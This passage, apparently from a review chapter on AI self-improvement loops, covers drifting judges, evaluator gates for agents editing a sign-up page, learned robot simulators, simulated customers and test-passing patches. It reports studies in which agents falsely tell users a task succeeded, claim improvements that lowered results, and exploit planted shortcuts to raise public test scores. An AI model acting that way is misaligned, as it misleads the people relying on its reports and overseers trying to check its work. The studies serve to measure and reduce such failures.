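Qₜ₊₁ − P = (1 − aₜ)(Qₜ − P)

Each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − aₜ. After T rounds, the fraction of the initial error that remains is the product

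(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ⋯ (1 − a_T)

As long as no share is 100%, this product falls to zero exactly when the shares add up to infinity. The table compares three schedules.

| External share in round t | Share in round 50 | Total over 50 rounds, in rounds' worth of data | Initial error left after 50 rounds | Left in the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 2.5 | 8% | None |
| 1/(t + 1) | 2% | 3.5 | 2% | None |
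| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.04% | 0.6 | 51% | 50% |

With shares of 1/(t + 1), the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which cancels to 1/(T + 1) and approaches zero. With shares of 1/(t + 1)², the product is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which equals (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)) and never falls below one half. The external share shrinks towards zero in both schedules, but only the first schedule shrinks it slowly enough to remove all the initial error.

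A developer should not conclude that external data can safely fade out, because the calculation leaves out three things.

In practice, each round uses a finite number of samples, which adds random error. Zenil and colleagues show that the total error still vanishes if the external shares add up to infinity and the number of samples multiplied by the external share grows without limit. Otherwise, some error can remain. With a constant 5% external share and a fixed number of samples from the mixture, the squared error levels off at about ten times the squared error from drawing the same number of samples once, directly from P.

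The calculation also leaves out verifier bias. In the earlier example, the truth was 10 and the verifier's estimate was 11. Suppose each round moves the model 20% of the way towards the verifier's estimate and 5% of the way towards the truth. The model settles at 10.8, where the two pulls balance. If the external share shrinks to zero while the verifier's pull stays the same, the model ends at 11, even on the 1/(t + 1) schedule.

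Finally, training can introduce new systematic errors. If each round adds one unit of error in the same direction, a constant 5% share of external data holds the total at 20 units. Under the 1/(t + 1) schedule, the total reaches 26 units after 50 rounds and keeps growing. A steady supply of external data is therefore safer than a shrinking one when the loop keeps producing errors.

Outside influence can also be measured in ways other than its share of the training data. Zenil and colleagues point out that a chess program can generate all its own games because the rules still determine who wins. Conversely, a large amount of real data may correct little if it only repeats what the model has already learned.

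### When the judge learns too

So far the judge has stayed the same, but many systems retrain it alongside the generator. The one-number example shows roughly what can go wrong. Suppose the generator starts at 8 and the judge at 11, and in each round both move 20% of the way towards each other. They converge to 9.5. If the judge moves only 5% per round while the generator still moves 20%, they converge to 10.4. In both cases they end up agreeing, but the true value of 10 doesn't affect where they meet. If something also pulled the judge a little towards the truth in every round, both would eventually reach 10.

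*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, a blog post (Sarr, 2026), simulates this with two small neural networks, a generator and a judge. The generator writes sequences of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are only 4,096 possible outputs and Sarr could calculate every result exactly. Each output has a fixed true quality, and the judge's initial estimates of it are partly accurate. When both networks updated continually, true quality rose in the first round and then barely moved, but the judge's scores kept rising while its ranking of outputs became less accurate. By the third round, the generator was producing almost the same sequence every time.

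| Method | Final true quality | Correlation between judge's ranking and true ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge updates continually | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Judge never updates | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Judge updates once per ten generator updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| The same, plus corrections from a few true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Judge receives continual corrections from true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

Freezing the judge stopped it from drifting but hardly improved the outputs, so drift was not the only problem. Slower updates gave the generator more time to explore before it settled on a few outputs. Sarr reports the best setting for each method of slowing or correcting the judge, which somewhat overstates how well the methods work. The simulation also involves no language, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how large the effect would be in a real system.

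Experiments with language models suggest that retraining the judge can help if its training labels don't come from its own scores. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained three models together: a challenger that writes difficult tasks, a solver that answers them, and a judge. The judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. The solver's answer should be better than the challenger's, since only the solver trains to answer well. An answer that the solver builds from easier subtasks should be better than one it writes in a single attempt.

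The system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while two comparison methods got worse after two rounds. It led by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without them. Chu and colleagues also report better results than with a frozen judge. But the loop was not fully closed, because the judge started as an existing reward model. The assumed ranking of the answers in each pair can also be wrong. For example, if answers built from subtasks tend to be longer, the judge could learn to prefer longer answers.

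A judge also needs recent examples. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), a judge trained on the current generator's answers gave better guidance than its previous version, while further training on the original generator's answers could make it worse. However, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that a retrained judge may apply a criterion such as "mathematical accuracy" differently, even when the written criteria stay the same. The survey suggests anchoring the scores to a fixed, capable judge or to human labels kept out of training.

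Using the same weights to write and judge answers can also make a model better at its training problems but worse at others. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write, compare and repair programs, with labels that came from running tests. Between the first and sixth rounds, its pass rate on the training problems rose from 59% to 70%, but its score on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 problems, fell from 79.9% to 77.4%. At the fifth round, it was 2.6 points behind a model trained only to write programs, and its KL divergence from the original model was about 34 times as large.

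The gap is about four problems in a single run, and most of the extra training was on repairing programs rather than judging them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about judges, but it suggests that one model's two tasks may interfere with each other even when the labels are accurate.

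## Evaluators that read an agent's account but not its results

A judge can reach a wrong verdict because it misjudges the facts it has, or because it lacks the fact that settles the matter. Zhou's maths judge had everything it needed in the problem and the solution, and it made far fewer errors once it had to write down its own answer first. That instruction wouldn't help a judge predict from a shop's new web page whether sales will rise, because the answer depends on what visitors do, which the page doesn't show.

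One way to tell whether a judge's error comes from poor reasoning or missing information is to ask whether a flawless reasoner could reach the right verdict from the same material. If it could, a stronger model or better instructions may fix the error. If it could only guess, the judge needs information it wasn't given.

An evaluator's limited access to results becomes a practical problem when agents work for long periods and decide for themselves whether each change was an improvement. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a user can set a goal, and an evaluator decides whether the agent has met it. The evaluator reads only the conversation and doesn't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users in its documentation to choose goals that the agent's own output can demonstrate. "All tests pass" works because the agent runs the tests and the results appear in the conversation,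 but for a goal like "more people sign up", the agent would also have to fetch the figures.

### An agent edits a sign-up page

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, gave an agent a goal of this second kind. The agent edited a website's landing page, marketing copy and sign-up steps to maximize sign-ups, or conversions.

A simulator counted the conversions among a fixed population of artificial visitors. Their chance of signing up depended on four properties of the site: whether the page had a clear button to start, how much data it loaded, how many steps the sign-up took, and how long the copy was. The agent did not know this formula. The simulator reused the same random draws in every cycle of a run, so the count could change only if the site changed.

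The agent and the simulator ran on separate networks. Before each run, the researchers confirmed that the agent could not fetch a secret string from the simulator's side. The agent could therefore raise the count only by changing the site, not by describing its work more favourably.

Each cycle had three steps.

1. The agent changed the site and explained why the change should help.
2. A gate accepted or rejected the change.
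3. An accepted change went live. After a rejection, the software restored the previous version and passed the gate's reasons to the agent.

The researchers compared three gates. The first relied on the agent's own claim and accepted any real edit that came with a rationale. The second was a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. The researchers instructed it to demand evidence, reject by default, and watch for decorative additions that make a page heavier. The third accepted a change only if measured conversions rose. Each gate controlled three runs of six cycles, 54 cycles in all, and the simulator measured every change, even when the gate could not see the result.

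### What each gate accepted

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but conversions stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. The gate relied on these claims, which were the same whether or not conversions rose, so it accepted everything. The conversion figures in the table are averages over three runs, which started from an average of 33.3.

| Gate | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes that didn't help | Real improvements rejected | Peak conversions | Final conversions |
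| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's own claim | 18 | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 9 | 44% | 38% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured conversions | 8 | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Every unhelpful change that the first two gates accepted made results worse. In one run gated by the agent's own claim, conversions rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles as the agent removed unnecessary steps and added a clear headline and button. It then added a line about other satisfied users, an email field on the landing page and a named testimonial. Each addition is standard marketing advice, but each lowered conversions, which ended at 91. The easy improvements were both plausible and effective, but once the agent had used them up, plausibility was a poor guide to whether a change would help.

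The stronger model's percentages correspond to accepting 5 of 8 real improvements and 4 of 10 harmful or useless changes, so it made errors in both directions. A judge that picked nine of the 18 changes at random would do at least this well about 32% of the time, so the experiment cannot show whether the stronger model was better than chance at this task.

### Was the judge short of facts or short of judgement?

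Park and Choi tested their explanation with a second task, in which the page itself showed whether the agent had succeeded. The site needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of copy. Every gate received this list. The stronger model now accepted every change that met more of the requirements and rejected all others, so its error rate fell from 44% to zero. The gate based on the agent's own claim still had a 50% error rate, because it accepted changes without checking them against the list.

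They conclude that the judge failed on the first task because it lacked information, not ability. It could work out a page's size and word count from the files, but not how much either mattered to visitors. That explanation is plausible, but the second task was also much easier, since counting steps takes less skill than predicting what visitors will do. A cleaner test would keep the original task and show the judge how earlier changes had affected conversions.

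Some of the judge's mistakes also look like poor judgement. It accepted a styled banner and a list of benefits that reduced conversions by 23 because they made the page heavier, although its instructions had warned about this. It also rejected two rewrites that increased conversions by 15 and 16, because it classed their links as broken. Either the links were broken and the fault lay with the simulator, which didn't test them, or they worked and the judge had misread files that it could see in full.

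### How much the gate needs to tell the agent

The gate based on measurements also gave the agent the number of conversions each change had gained or lost. The agent might have used these numbers to find better changes, which would be a benefit separate from blocking bad ones. To check, Park and Choi ran the task three more times with a gate that used the measurements but returned only "accept" or "reject".

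Final conversions averaged 110.0 when the agent did not see the numbers and 113.0 when it did. The individual runs ended at 122, 104 and 104 without the numbers and at 130, 117 and 92 with them. The difference in averages is much smaller than the spread between runs, so most of the benefit may come from the gate's decisions, though three runs per condition cannot rule out a moderate benefit from the numbers. A developer might therefore be able to withhold detailed results from the agent without losing many conversions. This would also make it harder for the agent to work out the scoring formula over a long run.

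### How far to trust the experiment

The paper is a draft report on a pilot that used one agent model, one judge model and three runs per gate. One run under measured conversions ended at 92, not far above the stronger model's average of 86.7, so more runs could change the ranking of the final results.

The third gate accepts only changes that raise conversions, so its error rate is zero by definition and its final count always equals its peak. The useful evidence is how often the other gates erred and that the judge's errors disappeared on the second task.

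Park and Choi also changed their definition of an error after drafting their plan. The draft counted only accepted changes that had no effect, and by that standard all three gates had an error rate of zero. They disclose this and report the error rates under both definitions. The new definition makes more sense, since accepting a harmful change is worse than accepting a useless one, but adopting it after drafting the plan makes the result exploratory.

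The visitors were simulated too. If the simulator had rewarded testimonials, the agent would have made fewer harmful changes and the judge would have looked better. Park and Choi defend their formula by citing experiments on real websites, where by some reports about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to improve the target measure. These experiments support their claim that a change's plausibility often doesn't match its effect, but not the size of the gap they measured. Real sign-ups are also noisy and slow to arrive, so a gate that accepts any measured rise would sometimes accept a chance rise and reject a real improvement.

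The conversion count is also an imperfect measure of success. When the agent removed the email verification step, conversions rose by 7 and the simulator counted the change as a success. The stronger model had rejected it because it would inflate the count with unverified sign-ups, and many site owners would agree with that decision. If the change were not counted as an improvement, the judge would have wrongly rejected two of seven improvements instead of three of eight.

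The experiment grew out of a real deployment in which an agent ran a consumer website for about six weeks and judged its own progress by whether it had produced new analysis. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while sign-ups, payments and visits stayed flat or at zero. The agent noticed the stagnation, but a new analysis of it also counted as progress. After the operators switched to an evaluator that read the website's records, the agent began releasing changes instead of writing analyses. Park and Choi do not claim that this one case shows cause and effect.

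### Agents that wrongly report success

In a simulated conversation, an airline's customer-service agent tells a passenger that it has updated a booking and refunded $686, but the database contains no record of this. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls this false success and looks for it in 9,876 customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of those (36%) the closing message claimed success.

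GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failures, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that an action must have worked instead of checking. False success made up nearly half of the failures on airline and retail tasks but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This difference would fit the idea that outside checks discourage false claims, but the telecom tasks differ in other ways and produced only 15 cases of false success.

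Advani then asked five language models to judge a sample of the conversations. Each judge was scored on the chance that it would give a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing would score 50%, and the best result in any configuration was 64%. The judge with that result scored 63% when given the full task specification, which the agent never had.

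The main problem here was how the judges weighed the evidence. The conversation records included the agents' tool calls and the booking or shopping system's replies, which contained clues that the judges missed. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs scored about 83% on tasks it was not trained on. If a reviewer checked only the 10% of conversations that each method ranked as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing messages, much as Zhou's judge gave too much weight to tidy solutions.

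However, the classifier learned from labelled outcomes which wording tends to accompany false success. It doesn't verify anything, and its score fell below 70% when it was moved between airline and retail tasks, in either direction. The judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, were also not the strongest models available today.

Advani repeated the study with programming agents that operate everyday apps for email, payments and shopping. When these agents failed and reported an outcome, they claimed success 76% of the time, excluding agent designs that always report success. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed the task. All the examples were failures, half with false claims of success and half with honest reports, so a perfect judge would answer "no" every time and score 50%. The judges' best score, 54%, is therefore weaker evidence of poor judging than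 it looks.

More complete records don't necessarily help either. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of autonomous agents, compared a judge that read only the transcript with the same judge when it also had the server's full audit logs. With the logs, the judge missed the same 12 safety violations, missed one more robustness problem than before, and raised two more false alarms. *Claw-Eval* therefore uses fixed programs to check every criterion that its designers can write as a rule, and leaves the rest to the judge.

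### Letting the evaluator look for itself

An evaluator with tools can open the files, query the database or search the web instead of relying on the records it receives. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such evaluators on 516 records of agents searching for information, managing data and using office software. For each record, the judge could either inspect the agent's environment in its final state or search the web. Access to tools raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines the share of accepted attempts that are correct with the share of correct attempts that are accepted, by 0.13, to 0.72.

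The gain is clear, but the score is still modest. If half the attempts are correct, a judge that accepts all of them has an F1 score of 0.67. Because of budget limits, Shi and colleagues tested only two models with tools, one of them small.

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for improvement by inspection. In its system, an actor does the task and an evaluator inspects the result, both using the same language model with fixed weights. Over three rounds, the system rewrites both roles' instructions and checks. In one task, the agent has to complete a budget workbook. The first evaluator only confirms that the expected labels and headers are there. A later version reads the expense and revenue cells, so the system can check whether the totals agree.

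Two rules limit the risk of a bad update. The system adopts a new evaluator only if a fixed reviewer prefers its report to the current evaluator's report on the same attempts, regardless of which is presented first. It adopts new instructions for the actor only if an attempt made with those instructions wins the comparison.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 600 office workflows from AutomationBench, 97 banking conversations and 133 professional documents from GDPval. The table's first two columns give the percentage of tasks passed, and the last gives a quality score. The Huxley–Gödel Machine (HGM) is an earlier method that searches for better agent instructions.

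| Method | AutomationBench | Banking | GDPval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 22.3 | 35.1 | 70.8 |
| Best of six attempts, fixed evaluator | 31.2 | 40.5 | 76.8 |
| HGM, no benchmark scores | 31.8 | 41.2 | 78.0 |
| Verify by Doing, without new inspections | 34.3 | 46.0 | 80.5 |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0 | 49.5 | 82.4 |
| HGM, guided by benchmark scores | 42.6 | 56.4 | 83.6 |

The two HGM rows compare the same method with and without true scores. On the office workflows, true scores add 10.8 points to HGM, while Verify by Doing, which doesn't use them, scores 5.2 points higher than unguided HGM. Verify by Doing makes up about half the difference between the two HGM versions on banking and most of it on professional documents. Guided HGM also used the benchmark scores to choose its final answers, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a realistic competitor.

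Inspection itself contributed 2 to 3.5 points. Results varied by about 2 points between runs, so these gains are less certain than the overall gain, although inspection helped on all three sets of tasks. Better checking also helped without new attempts, raising the pass rate from 31.2% to 35.8% when the final evaluator chose from the same six AutomationBench attempts as the original one.

The evaluator was also better than Park and Choi's judge at screening out harmful changes. Of the accepted changes to the actor's instructions that affected its benchmark score, about 22% were harmful, compared with 44% for the judge on the sign-up page. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the difference makes sense because an office workflow ends with a saved state that the evaluator can compare with the request, whereas the files contained nothing about the sign-up page's effect on visitors.

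Lin and colleagues say their method works without external feedback, meaning benchmark scores or reference answers. The evaluator still has some information that doesn't come from its own judgement, such as a number in a saved workbook or a customer record in a database. But it has to decide which facts to look up and what they mean, and it sometimes gets this wrong. In one finance task, it mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and selected a failed attempt.

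The method also uses extra computing and needs tasks that the system can repeat and inspect safely. Because the instructions reset after each task, the experiments do not show whether the evaluator would drift over a longer period. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that inspection can miss delayed effects and inaccessible records. On Park and Choi's website, an evaluator with tools could test every link and count every step, but it would still have to wait for people to visit the site to see how they respond.

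## How well simulations and automated tests predict real outcomes

A developer who doesn't want to wait for real visitors to a sign-up page can simulate them, as Park and Choi did with a formula. Other common substitutes for real results are models trained on recordings of the world, language models that play the customer, and automated tests. Researchers measure how good a substitute is by running the same attempts with the substitute and in the real world, then comparing the results.

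### Why errors grow in a learned simulator

A learned simulator, or world model, predicts what will happen next from the current situation and the agent's action. To simulate a longer period, it uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. Suppose it places a cup one centimetre too far to the left. The next prediction starts from that wrong position, so the simulated gripper may close on a cup that the real gripper would miss. If every step had a 1% chance of an error that later steps don't undo, 95% of five-step runs would stay accurate, but only 13% of 200-step runs and under 1% of 500-step runs.

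Training the agent inside the simulator adds a second problem. The simulator learned from the actions of an earlier version of the agent, so its data doesn't cover some situations the new version reaches. Training also favours behaviour the simulator overrates, just as it does with a judge.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, worked out how large the damage can be. If the agent earns a total reward of η̂ in the simulator, its real total η satisfies

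η ≥ η̂ − [2γr(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4rε_π/(1 − γ)]

Here r is the largest possible reward per step, ε_m is the simulator's error per step on the old agent's data, and ε_π measures how much the new agent's choices differ from the old agent's. The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight, so roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps count. Suppose r is 1, the simulator's error is 0.1% and the agent hasn't changed. With γ = 0.9, about 10 steps count and the possible loss is 0.18 out of a maximum reward of 10, or about 2%. With γ = 0.99, about 100 steps count and the possible loss rises to 19.8 out of 100, or about 20%.

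Short runs limit this loss. In a *branched rollout*, the simulator starts from a situation that really occurred and runs for only k steps. When the terms of Janner and colleagues' bound for this method are collected, the possible loss is

2r[γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε/(1 − γ)]

where ε is the simulator's error on the new agent's behaviour. The first part exists because the starting situations come from the old agent, and it shrinks as k grows. The second part grows with every simulated step. One more step improves the guarantee only while γᵏε_π is larger than ε. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 2% and ε = 1.8%, the best length is 11 steps.

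If ε is larger than ε_π, the best number of simulated steps is zero, so the developer should not use the simulator. Janner and colleagues first estimated ε cautiously as ε_m + 2ε_π, which always leads to this conclusion. They then measured the error and found that it grew more slowly than this estimate assumed as the agent changed, especially when the simulator had more training data, which justified using the simulator for a few steps.

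In experiments with a one-legged hopping robot, the best results came from runs that lengthened from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step runs kept much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps worked less well, and runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 steps of experience to match what a standard method achieved with 3 million. The "real" robots in these experiments were also simulated, using a conventional physics simulator, so the results don't directly show how well the method would work on physical machines.

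Reinforcement learning systems are still trained on a mix of simulated and real data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes training data with roughly 5 to 20 simulated steps for every real one, so about 5% to 17% of the steps are real. The real steps help limit the effect of the simulator's errors.

### Robots that train in learned simulators

Many recent robot simulators generate video, using a camera image and a sequence of arm movements to produce the images that should follow. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked one against a physical robot arm that stacked blocks, opened books, wiped a whiteboard, scooped snacks and drew circles. They replayed recorded movements from 50 clips in the simulator, including 30 in which the real robot had succeeded and 20 in which it had failed.

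After fine-tuning on expert demonstrations, the simulator showed success in 28 of the 30 real successes, but also in 11 of the 20 real failures. Demonstrations contain few failures, so the simulator had few examples of failed grasps to learn from. Adding the robot's own runs, including failures, to the training data changed these counts to 26 and 1.

When the simulator was used to judge success, its false-positive rate fell from 55% in the first version to 5% in the second, while its true-positive rate fell only from 93% to 87%. By the odds rule, one round of ideal filtering would multiply the odds of success by 1.7 with the first version and by about 17 with the second. The figure of 17 is rough because the 5% rate is based on a single error in 20 clips.

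Guo and colleagues then used the simulator in a self-improvement loop. In each round, the robot made 50 real attempts at each type of task, the researchers retrained the simulator on them, and the simulator generated 500 simulated attempts per task. A separate model picked out the successful simulated attempts, and the robot trained on these together with its real successes. After two rounds, the robot's real success rate had risen by 39.2 percentage points. The simulated attempts contributed 11.6 of those points, so most of the gain came from real experience. On the drawing task, the robot did worse when the researchers left the real successes out of its training.

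Other groups report gains on physical robots. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), average success on four tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1% after reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, gave less weight to simulated sequences that looked unreliable and raised success on two tasks from 67.5% to 80.0%. Training in a learned simulator can improve real performance, although each study covers only a few tasks.

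The remedies for compounding error resemble those from 2019. *WoVR* (2026) documents grasps that succeed in simulation but fail in reality, and starts simulated runs at critical moments of a task so that the simulator has fewer steps to predict. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) finds that near misses are especially hard to simulate because a tiny error in the movement decides the outcome. Its method adds the updated agent's runs to the simulator's training data so that the simulator keeps up with the agent's behaviour.

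### Better at ranking than at predicting success rates

Developers also use learned simulators to compare robot policies, the programs that choose a robot's movements, before trying them on real robots. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google video model ranked eight policies accurately across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, but its predicted success rates were lower than the actual rates.

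*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions. GPT-5 classified each generated video as a success or a failure. A correlation cannot reveal a constant offset, so a simulator that added 20 points to every policy's real success rate would still score 1. The simulator also received each policy's sequence of movements in advance, so the test did not cover policies reacting to simulated images. When they do, an error in one image can change every movement after it.

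The size of the error can depend on how often the robot succeeds. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared simulators on 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty. For the baseline simulators, the relationship between the true success rate x and the predicted rate y was

y = 0.919x + 0.087

A policy that always fails would get a predicted success rate of about 9%, and one that succeeds half the time would get 55%. The overestimate disappears near 100%. A judge that accepted every success and 9% of failures would produce almost the same line. The overestimate is therefore largest on tasks the robot mostly fails, as it was for the maths judge on problems its generator mostly failed.

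The method in *DreamTrue* cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and nearly removed the overall bias. But the true rates came from another simulation, so the result doesn't show how well the method predicts what a physical robot will do.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Simulated people are harder to check because there is no single correct way for a customer to behave. The most thorough comparison of language models and people playing customers uses τ-bench, which tests how an agent handles airline and retail requests under a company's rules. A language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same roles. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

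The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models in that role, up to 77.8%. Four models built specifically to imitate people produced lower success rates than real people did, which the researchers attribute to poor instruction-following.

The general-purpose models made the agent's job easier. They tended to supply all the details at once, stay polite and change approach when the agent made a mistake, while people wrote terse messages and sometimes complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small trial, instructions to behave more like the real participants made some habits more realistic but lowered the overall resemblance score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

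Part of the gap comes from variation among people. The researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the differences in success rate across the groups. On this measure, separate batches of people differed from each other by about 8 points. GPT-4o differed from people by about 10 points and GPT-5.1 by 17, so the gap for the best simulated customers was not much larger than the variation among people.

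An average can also hide large errors. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks based on how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. They picked three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20, so the simulated average was 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent averaged 45.2%, within five points of the simulated figure. But it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

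The first of these differences is probably exaggerated, because five attempts are too few to measure a low success rate well. An agent that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row. Some tasks in the hardest group would therefore probably look easier in any new test, even with the same simulated customer. This doesn't explain why the agent did so much worse with people on the 60% tasks.

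The simulation also represented some groups better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated results differed from real ones by an average of 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 points for African American Vernacular English speakers. An agent trained only on simulated customers could improve for some real customers while its failures with others went unnoticed. The agent's score also depended on which model played the customer. On the full set of retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

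Simulated users can work well when the agent needs little from them. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a robot agent looks for objects and asks the user questions when it is unsure which one to pick. It succeeded in 29 of 50 tasks with a simulated user and 27 of 50 with a human, a difference that could easily be chance. The results were close even though the human's answers averaged 4.3 words and the simulated user's averaged 30.2. Most of the extra failures with the human came from answers too brief to tell the target from similar objects.

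### A judge can make simulated people less realistic

Training a model against a judge to make it better at simulating people can fail even when the judge sees what a person really said. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. In some runs, a judge scored each predicted line by how well its meaning and information matched the real reply. In others, training directly raised the probability the model gave to the real reply.

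The table shows the average log-probability of real replies, where values closer to zero are better, and how often human raters preferred the model's reply to the real one. Raters would prefer a perfect imitation half the time.

| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Preferred to the real reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning first | −10.2 | 0% |
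| Real replies | −1.72 | 47.3% |
| Real replies, with reasoning first | −1.24 | 49.8% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, and rose most when the model could reason before replying. But the replies became long and overly accommodating, with details that scored well but that people wouldn't say. The preference test was small, with two raters and 100 samples, but the log-probabilities are consistent with its result.

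Language models also give lenient ratings when they stand in for users after a conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same survey as the human participants. Its overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale, and its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher by 55%. It was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the agent had completed the task, so a single correction for leniency would not fix all its answers.

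### Patches that pass the tests

Automated tests check what a program does, which should make them more dependable than a simulated opinion. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent solves a problem if its patch, a proposed change to the code, passes the project's tests. In practice, maintainers read a patch and decide whether to merge it into the software.

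METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often project maintainers would reject code that passes automated tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches from five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

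METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this 68%, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. On average, the maintainers' scores were 35 points lower than the test scores before this adjustment and 24 points lower after it. Roughly half the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the software or failed to fix the reported problem.

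The models in the study had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, so the models might have written acceptable patches if they had been able to revise them. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the human patches changed only about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR study compared tests with reviews by METR staff on tasks that averaged over 500 changed lines, but it covered only one model and 18 tasks. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing, because the apparent trend depends on which models are compared.

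METR connects the result to its early 2025 finding that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers. The best models at the time could already solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. If many of their patches needed further work, developers would have spent part of the time they saved repairing those patches.

### When an agent can optimise the test score

The gap between test scores and real outcomes can widen when an agent works towards the score directly. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents three data-modelling tasks and a public test score to maximise, and kept a test set hidden from them. Each task contained a shortcut that raised only the public score.

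In one task, every row of data belonged to a source such as a user or a device. The same sources appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a source's earlier results instead of learning how the measurements predict the outcome. The hidden set contained new sources, which had no earlier results to look up. Agents could solve the task without this shortcut, but they used it in 82.5% of runs.

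Across three tasks and seven agents, 57.1% of runs exploited a shortcut. Telling the agents not to exploit shortcuts lowered the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Language models judged which runs were exploitative, and the hidden scores support their judgments because every run they marked as exploitative in the two number-prediction tasks did worse on the hidden data. The researchers planted the shortcuts, so the rates don't measure how often agents would find one in ordinary work.

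Goodhart's law applies even to a score from a program that makes no mistakes. For robots, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping independent outcome tests outside the update loop, so that their results don't feed into the updates they assess.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

A research proposal can look promising to reviewers without working, just as a web page can to a judge who only reads it. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from a language model. Each spent more than 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

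When reviewers had seen only the proposals, they had rated the model's ideas higher than the experts' ideas. After execution, the scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more, and the lead disappeared. Even a simulated reviewer that perfectly predicted the reviewers' first ratings would therefore have favoured the model's ideas, because those ratings were made without the experimental results.

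AI agents can write working code and run experiments, yet still produce papers that experts reject. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both resulting papers. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may prefer their own approach to a question.

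### Real-world measures have faults too
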